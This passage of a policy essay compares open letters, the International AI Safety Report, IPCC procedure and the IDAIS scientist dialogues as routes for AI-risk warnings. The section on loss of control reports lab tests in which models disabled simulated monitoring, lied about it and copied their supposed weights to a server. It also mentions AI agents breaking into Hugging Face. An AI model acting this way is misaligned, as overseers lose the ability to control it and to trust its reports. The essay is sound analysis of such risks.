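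For the interim report, Bengio refused input from companies to avoid conflicts of interest, though Japan's nominee to the panel worked for Sony. He opened the review to companies for the next edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have commented on drafts since. OpenAI joined them in 2026. In the report, an asterisk marks any reference that was published by an AI company or is a preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies.

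Contributing to the report also commits a scientist to less than signing a letter does. According to the disclaimer at the front, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government. Sayash Kapoor, who attacked the pause letter, has been one of the writers since 2025, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan has been a senior adviser for all three editions, but neither has to defend the whole text. Vardi and Schneier, who disagreed with much of what they had signed or with how others read it, had no disclaimer to point to. The drawback of the disclaimer is that an official cannot cite a hundred experts as agreeing with any particular sentence in the report.

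### The editions and the governments behind them

The interim report came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated the panel, along with the EU and the UN. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, followed in January 2025 with 96 experts. The same thirty countries, the EU and the UN had nominees, as did the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

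The writers finished the report on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had done well on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio and many others had thought out of reach. Bengio added a chair's note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their assessments. In October 2025 he began issuing shorter updates, explaining in the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that a yearly report could not keep pace with AI. The first update covered new capabilities. The second, which the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) dates to 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management.

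*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the second full edition, came out on 3 February with guidance from more than 100 experts. It lists 29 nominating nations, alongside the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the United States is no longer among them. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of panel members, updated in July 2025, had still included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. According to the newsletter *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He called this largely symbolic, but added that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

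It isn't clear what a government would have been signing, because the 2024 rules don't include a signing step. The organisers' press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), described the report as "backed by" the panel. Bengio and colleagues wrote, more carefully, that the panel had provided only technical feedback. In practice, a government that backs the report has nominated an expert and left that person's name on the list, which is much less than agreeing with the findings.

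Nobody has established why the United States withdrew. The Trump administration was leaving other international bodies at the time, so American officials may not have objected to the text itself. Either way, a rule against recommending policies was not enough to keep the support of the government whose country has the most advanced AI companies.

### How the wording on loss of control changed

Loss of control is one of the most contested topics in the report. It means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The report's account of it has changed with each edition.

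| Edition | AI systems at the time | Likelihood in future | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | The risk "appears negligible" | Experts ranged from "implausible" to "likely"; some called it a low-likelihood risk with high severity | Mathematical models of idealised agents, with weak support from early experiments |
| January 2025 | Not capable of undermining human control | The same range, but "low-likelihood" had become "modest-likelihood" | Tests of OpenAI's o1, which showed rudimentary forms of some relevant abilities |
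| February 2026 | "Early signs" of relevant abilities, at levels too low for loss of control | Uncertain, with potentially extreme severity | Laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it |

Over the three editions, the evidence changed much more than the conclusion. In 2024 the writers had to rely heavily on mathematical results about agents with randomly chosen goals, and they warned that real developers don't choose goals at random. By 2026 they could describe experiments in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated monitoring, and one model had copied to a new server what researchers told it were its weights. Models had also become better at recognising tests, which makes a reassuring test result less reliable. But each edition concluded that existing systems posed no serious risk of this kind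 and that experts disagreed about later ones.

The change from "low" to "modest" is harder to assess because neither edition gives the number of experts who held each view. Readers can't tell whether opinion had shifted or someone had only chosen a different adjective.

Their treatment of the extinction statement changed too. In 2024 Bengio and the other writers noted that several hundred researchers had signed it, "though without explicitly referring to loss of control", and added that scientists' opinions could not replace research. Eight months later the writers described loss of control as one of the concerns that had led people to sign. This was probably true of many signatories, but the sentence they signed mentions no cause, so the 2024 wording was more accurate. After using the signatures as evidence in two editions, the writers cited research on both sides in the 2026 section and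 did not quote the statement.

The 2026 report's wording soon became dated. At the launch, Bengio told Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The Hugging Face intrusion in July happened on real systems rather than in a simulation, though it did not meet the report's definition of loss of control because the company contained it. Even so, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios. It recommended continuing to monitor the abilities that could make them possible, which is close to what a reader might take from the 2026 report.

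### The IPCC's procedure

The UK government published the rules for the AI report and said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988. The AI report and the IPCC both avoid prescribing policy. They differ most in how much power they give governments.

| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
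|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Member governments elect the chair and a bureau of senior scientists | The UK chose Bengio |
| Scope | Governments approve the outline | The chair decides after consulting the panel |
| Authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate; the bureau selects | The chair appoints |
| Review | Experts comment on two drafts and governments on the second; the IPCC publishes comments and replies | Outside specialists read early drafts, then the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment; the writers use feedback "where appropriate" |
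| Final wording | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the long chapters as a whole | The chair decides |
| Dissent | Governments seek consensus; a country can ask to have its objection recorded | A panel member can ask for a printed note |
| Interval | Five to seven years between full assessments | About a year, with shorter updates in 2025 |

In an IPCC approval session, delegates from the 195 member governments review the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence with the scientists who wrote it. Each sentence appears on a screen, and any delegation can object to it. The scientists propose new wording or explain why they can't accept a change that would contradict the chapters. The delegates move on when nobody objects. This can take a week or two, often with sessions through the night.

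By the end of the approval process, governments that dislike the findings have agreed to them in writing. In 2021, governments including Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters approved the statement that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. A minister whose delegation approved that statement can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists. No government has approved the AI report's findings in this way.

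Governments can also use the session to remove text that embarrasses them. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 assessment, complained that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. They could agree only by deleting anything that made even one country uncomfortable. The full chapter remained, but few ministers read the full chapters.

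The IPCC's procedure would also be too slow for AI. If governments had commissioned an assessment in 2021, before ChatGPT, it might only now be reaching its approval session. Because the IPCC works by consensus, its rules would have let an American delegation that disliked the 2026 edition weaken it for everyone, whereas Bengio's rules only let the delegation withdraw its name. The AI report gained speed and independence this way, but gave up the government commitment that makes IPCC summaries hard to disown.

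### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN now has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions and were chosen in a search across 140 countries, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, a few days before a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The report covers seven domains, including human rights, child safety, education and the environment, so it includes much that Bengio and colleagues left out in February. The next annual report is due in May 2027, and the panel plans to publish briefs on fast-moving issues in the meantime.

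Before the UN had settled on a design, an Oxford submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed a compromise between the two procedures. An advisory council could amend the text if two-thirds of its members supported each amendment. The council would aim for consensus on the final report and approve it by the same majority if it couldn't reach one, and the report would note dissenting opinions. This would let governments commit to a text without giving any one of them a veto, but an outvoted country could still disown the result, much as the United States did in February.

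In Geneva the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline, while the American speaker, a White House adviser, talked about adoption and economic growth. The panel's broad scope may make it more acceptable to countries that worry less about runaway AI than about being left out. But it could also weaken the panel's standing with researchers, since 40 people cannot have deep expertise in everything from classroom software to cyberattacks.

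### Neutral about what?

Scientists who recommend no policies can still influence policy by choosing which risks to study. Loss of control was one of 13 risks with its own section in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and one of eight in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the sections on bias, environmental damage, privacy, copyright, market concentration, and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries.

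Several of the dropped topics concern existing harms and abuses of power, which Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had accused the pause letter's drafters of neglecting. An official who reads only the 2026 edition will therefore get a picture of AI risk closer to the drafters' than to their critics'. This can affect policy even though the report makes no recommendations, because governments seldom fund work on a risk they haven't heard of.

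The writers have good replies. They announced the change and gave their reasons. The governments at Bletchley had emphasised frontier risks when they set the project up, and the UN panel was going to cover the rest. A report about everything would also have been longer and shallower. The writers still covered some present harms, with sections on fraud, intimate images made without consent, unreliable systems and jobs. They were open about the choice and had grounds for it, but it wasn't neutral, because no choice of scope could be.

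The writers have also come close to making recommendations. In the conclusion of the interim report, Bengio and the other writers gave mild advice, invoking the precautionary principle to call for urgent efforts to reach agreement and for money and work to study and reduce the risks. In 2026 they framed the whole report around an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures and those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. They described both dangers fairly. The UN panel put more weight on the second, warning that governments might get clear evidence only when it was too late to use it, which few officials would take as a reason to wait.

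Some readers have missed the rule against recommendations. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, titled its summary of the 2026 edition *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The law firm Lewis Silkin, on a web page titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), described the first edition as a call for urgent action. If busy professionals read recommendations into a text whose writers disclaimed them, leaving them out may protect the scientists less than the rule's drafters hoped.

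### The chair who also signs letters

Bengio decides the wording of a report that is supposed to present the debate objectively, yet by the time the 2026 edition appeared he had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. In September he co-wrote the paper on an intelligence explosion. Later that month, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents had taken actions that would be crimes if a human had committed them, and that the companies had "no convincing technical solutions". He called this an unprecedented threat.

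In 2010, after errors came to light in one of the IPCC's assessments, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC. The reviewers noted complaints that its leaders had publicly advocated particular climate policies, and warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt its credibility. They were worried about what the leaders said outside the reports, because people who distrust a chair tend to distrust the report as well.

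Bengio also has an interest in one of the remedies. Among the ways to reduce loss of control, the 2026 writers mention AI systems that make predictions but do not act as agents, and could help oversee less trustworthy ones. Bengio leads LawZero, a non-profit set up to build such systems. The writers treat the idea as one research direction among several and don't oversell it, and the list of contributors shows LawZero beside Bengio's name. But the passage doesn't mention the connection, so an official who read only that section would miss it.

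His defenders can point out that the UK government chose him after he had signed both texts, so nobody was deceived. Anyone who understands the subject well enough to chair the report is likely to have an opinion about it. A chair with known views may even be safer than one with hidden views, since reviewers know what to look for. The writers include people who disagree with him, and other contributors have been more reserved in public. China Daily's coverage of the launch quoted lead writer Stephen Clare as saying only that policymakers should try to understand the "potentially quite wild situation" we are in.

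The best evidence in Bengio's favour is the report's text. In February 2026 he approved the sentence "Current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks", which a campaigner would have had good reason to cut. He seems to have kept the report more cautious than his speeches, but outsiders can't fully check this because they don't see the reviewers' comments or how the writers responded to them. The IPCC publishes both, and Bengio could do the same without giving up control of the wording. The UK could also appoint a co-chair who is sceptical of catastrophic risk.

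The UN panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, don't balance each other in this way. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that, on the day the panel's report came out, Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said the forces driving AI forward were not the ones that would deliver its benefits. Her remark is a judgement about companies and markets that a scientific assessment can't easily establish. Bengio also leads both the panel and the other report, whose omitted risks the panel is supposed to cover, so critics who think he neglects present harms have to complain to the same person about both.

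### Showing the evidence or citing the experts

Another possible advantage of a report over a letter is that its writers have room to explain how scientists know what they claim to know. Kim (2025) tested the value of such explanations in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Missouri. Kim randomly assigned 1,435 participants to a control group or to one of four versions of an article about the effects of climate change in Miami. Two versions explained in detail how scientists had reached their findings, while the other two relied mainly on the scientists' authority. Kim also varied whether the article named a human or an AI as its author.

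People who read the explanations accepted the message significantly more than those who read the appeals to authority, but they did not support climate policies more strongly. Naming an AI as the author had no direct effect on either result. Kim's analysis suggests that the explanations worked mainly because readers felt less pressure on their freedom to decide for themselves. This is less certain than the main result because Kim could randomly assign which article people read, but not how much pressure they felt.

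The extinction statement relies almost entirely on the authority of its signatories, while the 2026 report's section on loss of control describes experiments and how the models behaved in them. Kim's result therefore gives some reason to expect the public to find the report more convincing than the statement. A demand for a moratorium could plausibly also feel more like pressure than a description of experiments does. But Kim did not vary whether an article asked for anything, so the experiment can't show that leaving out recommendations helps. Letter writers can explain their evidence too, as Chan and colleagues did in September while also proposing policies.

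There are other reasons for caution. The evidence that climate change is harming Miami is strong, so learning how scientists gathered it gives readers good reason to be impressed, but readers who learn how researchers study loss of control will also find out that many of the results come from artificial tests. Kim's participants were given the article to read, whereas the 2026 report runs to more than 150 pages before the references. Most people will see only a headline saying that experts are worried, which is again an appeal to authority. The participants also were not officials with advisers to read the full report for them.

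Kim's result on policy support may matter most for the choice between a report and a letter. Readers became more willing to accept the science but no more willing to act on it. The pause letter was meant to get governments to act. Bengio and colleagues could fully succeed in explaining the evidence without changing officials' views on what to do about it.

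## What can closed dialogues between scientists do that open letters cannot?

Since October 2023, Bengio and other Western scientists have also been meeting Chinese colleagues behind closed doors, in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Each meeting ends with a signed statement, and at some of them the participants have presented it to officials in person. For this work, the scientists need to be credible to officials, often only a handful of them. In 2024 the participants compared their task to scientific cooperation during the Cold War. The best-known example, the Pugwash conferences, may well have helped to change Soviet policy on missile defence, but nobody has shown that IDAIS has changed any government's policy.

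### Talking before signing

Suppose an American and a Chinese researcher both think governments should keep a register of the largest AI training runs. If the American says so in an open letter, critics can ask why the United States should restrict itself when China might not. In a closed meeting, the two can ask each other what their governments would accept and look for ways a company could cheat. They can also drop a bad idea without retracting it in public. If they agree, each can tell an official at home that well-informed people on the other side would accept the same rule.

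Diplomats call such unofficial talks Track II diplomacy (Track I is official). These talks depend on scientists whom officials already trust. A Turing Award may get someone a meeting with a minister, but an adviser unknown to the public can be more useful than Hinton if the minister has relied on that adviser for years.

Participants in a dialogue can also help write the statement they sign, whereas most signatories of the pause letter could only accept or decline the text. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the scientists and governance experts drafted the latest statement during a three-day meeting. A signature on such a statement should be better evidence of what the signatory believes, although outsiders don't know how much the organisers had written beforehand.

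### From Ditchley to London

Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, were both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) names three partners: the Ditchley Foundation, the non-profit FAR AI, and CHAI itself, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, another non-profit, hosted the meetings in Venice, Shanghai and London with local partners.

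IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists 19 signatories for the first statement and 24 to 32 for each of the next three. Most signatories are academics, but the lists also include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and staff of Anthropic, ByteDance and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

| Meeting | What the participants agreed | Most specific demand |
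|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Governments should register powerful models, require outside audits and be able to shut down systems that cross red lines | Developers spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines and a plan for enforcing them | Access to global markets depends on an international audit of each country's rules |
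| Venice, September 2024 | National safety authorities should prepare jointly for emergencies; states should fund research on verification | Developers of the most capable models submit a quantitative argument that the design is safe |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give safety assurances, states should agree on verifiable red lines, and researchers should design systems to be safe from the start | An international body coordinates standards and verification |
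| London, April 2026 | States should treat cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups using AI as a common threat | Legally agreed thresholds trigger testing and delay a model's release |

At Ditchley the participants had asked for red lines without drawing any. Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out five:

- **Replication or improvement:** no system should be capable of copying or upgrading itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. The ban extends to building new systems that are at least as capable.
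- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

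Three of these red lines forbid an ability, so a system could cross them before it had harmed anyone, and a developer could detect this by testing. By the Shanghai meeting, IDAIS was describing red lines as actions that AI must never take. Companies can accept that version more easily because they could keep a dangerous but well-guarded model, but a regulator might learn of a breach only after it had happened.

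None of the five lines contains a number, and words such as "unduly" and "serious" are open to dispute. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a critic could say that the models plainly had the forbidden ability to attack, while OpenAI could reply that nobody had suffered a serious loss. The first line also has a large exception for human approval. If managers approve each step, a company could automate most of its AI research without crossing the line, although Chan and colleagues feared that this process could lead to an intelligence explosion.

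The enforcement plan is bolder than the lines themselves. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line. Governments would register models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice participants added early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before models above them were trained further or deployed. The participants were less exact about money, asking for "a significant fraction" of research spending when they had previously asked twice for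 a third. Futurism found the statement strong on remedies but fairly vague about the risks and how they might come about.

In Shanghai the signatories stopped describing the danger as mostly in the future and wrote that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The next year's London statement is mainly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI, and mentions loss of control only briefly. Unlike the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice texts, it names the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. The focus on terrorists was probably shrewd, since both governments can oppose them without admitting that their own companies are dangerous. The signatories also expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a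 year, a forecast that people can check in April 2027.

### From a manifesto to Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences grew out of an open letter. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test went wrong and dropped radioactive fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto against nuclear weapons that he had signed with Albert Einstein and nine others. Ten of the eleven signatories had won a Nobel Prize or later did. They warned that the future of the human race was in doubt and urged scientists from East and West to meet.

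*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how 22 scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 at the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The organisers invited them as individuals, not as representatives of governments. They talked in private and then published their main findings, much as IDAIS does now. Eaton was the first funder, but many Americans saw his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet, and the organisers soon broke with him to protect their neutrality.

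Pugwash later received a great deal of credit, including the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which it shared with its long-serving secretary general, Joseph Rotblat. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, had already claimed in 1972 that Pugwash proposals had led to six agreements, among them the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Evangelista (2023) reproduces his list in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. But Millionshchikov was writing to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, he wanted to justify continued government support. His list is therefore poor evidence of Pugwash's influence.

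At the other extreme, many observers consider the influence of such groups negligible and credit the Reagan administration alone with ending the Cold War. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista disputes this in *Unarmed Forces*, drawing partly on Soviet archives. Other researchers have examined his case about missile defence most closely.

### What the missile treaty shows

Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming warheads. American scientists came to think these defences were dangerous for two reasons. A country facing a well-defended rival could build more warheads until it could overwhelm the defences. And in a crisis, each side would have a reason to attack first, because the attack would weaken the other side's retaliation enough that defences might stop it. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two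 defended sites.

In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examines each link in Evangelista's evidence that Pugwash helped change the Soviet government's mind, and some links are stronger than others.

There is good evidence that scientists persuaded other scientists. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who knew him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. He could have read the argument in American journals, but they made it in terms of American interests. In person, people he had come to trust could explain why limits would also suit the Soviet Union.

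It is harder to trace how the argument passed from the scientists to the leaders. Soviet participants had connections to the leadership, and government officials attended a smaller Soviet-American meeting in December 1967 that grew out of Pugwash. But there is very little evidence that scientists appealed to the leaders directly, though Soviet secrecy may explain why. Evangelista, who had worked in the archives, told an interviewer that they held less than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

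It is also unclear whether the leaders needed persuading. They may already have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up almost nothing by signing. If they still had hopes for it, the scientists' argument was probably crucial. Rani considers the two possibilities about equally likely but still calls the treaty a "big win" for Track II diplomacy. A reader rightly commented that these two judgements are in tension. An even chance of having been crucial to a treaty between nuclear powers would make the conferences well worth holding, but their influence is not documented.

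Rani also chose Pugwash because it looked like a success, so the case can show what dialogues achieve at their best but not what they usually achieve. Even there, the American scientists brought the other side an argument they had worked out before the meetings. The talks also seem to have built trust among scientists, but probably not among officials.

Personal access mattered a great deal. Evangelista thinks that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to Soviet leaders, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* recounts that the physicist Evgeny Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising politician, to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. Velikhov needed standing with only one man, and he was lucky that it was Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and stopped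 Soviet nuclear tests that August.

### Has IDAIS changed an official position?

IDAIS has certainly given its participants access to policymakers. On the second day in Beijing, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. Only the organisers have reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and one of the Politburo's 24 members. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, the official accounts don't reveal which risks they discussed.

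Chinese policy language has since come to resemble the statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) uses very similar words. The Venice participants had proposed both kinds of system almost two years earlier.

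However, resemblance is weak evidence of influence. China's Global AI Governance Initiative said that AI should always remain under human control, but Xi announced it on 18 October 2023, the day the scientists began their first meeting at Ditchley, so they can't have given him the idea there. Other people were also making the same proposals. A separate group of American and Chinese experts met in Beijing in November 2025 and called for cooperation against biological misuse by non-state actors, according to NTI, a security non-profit in Washington. If both governments now do what the London statement recommends on biology, it will be hard to tell who influenced them.

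The clearest trace of IDAIS is in a framework for managing severe risks that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. An accompanying report gives the results of testing 18 models against these red lines and indicators. The categories are close to the Beijing list, the indicators resemble the Venice thresholds, and two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. But Western companies had already been using similar categories in their own safety policies, and the framework doesn't bind government ministries.

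The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems and take a different form in each, which may be how influence usually begins. International officials have noticed the dialogues. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements. The citation shows that somebody read the statements, but not that they changed anyone's position. Showing that would require a draft, a memo or an official's testimony that connects a decision to a dialogue, and nobody has publicly produced one.

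A bigger gap is that IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in two cities but none with senior American ones. Persuading only the Chinese government could still help, because it can regulate China's own companies, but it would not produce the international audits that the Beijing signatories wanted. The comparison with Pugwash is also too favorable to IDAIS, because Soviet and American scientists in 1957 had almost no other chance to discuss security. Evangelista points out that Chinese and American scientists have far more contact, so a meeting between them is less unusual, and he leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the access that Soviet ones had.

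Some Chinese scholars are impatient too. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published by Tsinghua's centre for security studies, Dong (2025) describes people identifying shared risks at "conference after conference" and sees a paradox behind their "apparent consensus".

### Can participants speak for themselves?

A New York Times report on the Venice meeting, reposted by Portside, noted that several Chinese signatories work for research institutions that receive state money and advise the government. One Shanghai signatory directs the AI institute of a state think tank that helps to write China's technical standards. A sceptical American official might therefore suspect that these people say whatever Beijing finds useful. American critics similarly called Pugwash a Communist front, and the Chinese government did control its Pugwash delegation to serve state interests.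 American participants also faced constraints. Some kept in close touch with the White House, and in the early 1960s the State Department forbade certain government advisers to pursue separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

These ties make a signature weaker evidence of private belief, but without them a dialogue would have no route into government. Evangelista thinks that a KGB agent who attended Pugwash may have reported on it directly to the Soviet leadership, in which case surveillance helped the Americans' argument reach them. When the audience is officials, closeness to power can count for more than independence, which is hard to reconcile with Bourdieu's view that political authority comes from independence. Scientists still need enough independence to convince the other side that they are not just reading a script, and Soviet participants had to work hard to do so.

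One test of a closed dialogue is whether its signatories go beyond their governments' positions, as they did in Beijing. They proposed letting an international audit decide a country's access to world markets, which neither China nor the United States has offered to do. Fu Ying's signature suggests that a former senior diplomat thought the proposal safe to endorse, though it doesn't prove that Beijing would accept it.

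### The same people again

Bengio, Hinton and Russell had all signed the extinction statement before they signed the Shanghai text. Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, who head the organisations behind the two 2023 texts, also signed in Shanghai. An official who dismissed the earlier letters has little reason to be persuaded by the same names on a third text, or on the wider call for red lines that followed in September 2025.

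The overlap in signatories is smaller than it looks, though, because only six people signed all of the first four IDAIS statements, and two of those were organisers. An American official would learn more from the Chinese signatories, such as the head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research, who both signed the statement on red lines. Pugwash also worked partly through repeated meetings. The leader of the Soviet delegation changed his mind only after meeting the same Americans several times.

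His example points to a more serious weakness in IDAIS, which mostly brings together people who already worry about catastrophic AI. He arrived as a sceptic, so his conversion is evidence that the argument could persuade an informed opponent. None of the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors, who objected to the pause letter, signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. Published accounts of the dialogues don't describe any participant who came in doubting the danger and left convinced. Without sceptics, private discussion can improve the wording of a proposal but hardly tests the belief behind it. Inviting a few well-known doubters from each country would help more than adding another Turing Award winner.

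### Who can check a closed meeting?

Readers of an IDAIS statement can't see which proposals the participants rejected, who objected, or what they told officials afterwards. Confidentiality lets Chinese researchers say more than they would if they expected to be quoted. IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese with the signatories' names, so outsiders can at least hold people to the final text.

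The English and Chinese versions of the statements don't always match. The Ditchley signatories wrote in English that AI "may pose an existential risk" in the coming decades, but in Chinese they wrote that it will. In English, developers should satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross red lines, while in Chinese they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence. The English version of the London statement puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

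These are probably translation errors, but they mean that officials in Washington and Beijing have been reading slightly different warnings from the same scientists. IDAIS could correct them without revealing anything that participants said in private. It could also publish its agendas and the names of the officials it meets, and release fuller records after ten years or so, since historians of Pugwash are still trying to reconstruct conversations from the 1960s.

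## Do rival statements and repeated letters weaken the effect of a signature?

Hinton and Bengio have signed so many warnings since 2023 that an attentive reader learns little about their views from another, though it may still sway people who don't keep count. Rival statements probably weaken a signature more than repetition does, because people who see two experts disagree tend to overlook how many others take each side. The field mainly risks losing credibility with the public, and less so with officials, whose advisers can keep count for them.

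### Four letters and their signatories

Apart from Pacing the Frontier, scientists signed four prominent public letters between September 2025 and October 2026. Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, about AI that would significantly outperform every human at essentially all mental tasks. The institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, and a group of academics published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) in October. The table counts researchers in computing, engineering and the natural sciences as scientists.

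| Letter | Request | Who signed | Share of scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on verifiable red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026 | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | About two in five of the 65 people profiled on the campaign's page |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Anyone who wished to | Three of the first ten names; unknown for the rest |
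| Pro-Human, March 2026 | 33 principles, from an off-switch for powerful AI to limits on monopolies | Unions, churches, parents' groups, politicians, actors and academics | Two of the first 30 individual endorsers, eight of the first 50 |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Isolation of models capable of cyberattacks, an international body on containment, and public reporting of failures | 420 people in 34 countries | Nearly all; a few are scholars of law or politics |

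The organisers of the Global Call gave examples of red lines, such as never letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but did not ask anyone to endorse a particular one. They left the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. They were much firmer about the deadline for an agreement. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached one.

The superintelligence statement had 32,214 signatures soon after its launch. Its own page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's index of letters lists 134,015, presumably a more recent count.

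### From scientists to a coalition

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories of the superintelligence statement the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The first ten names included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but also Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Reporters noticed the celebrities, and the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg, 2025) named the prince before Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics.

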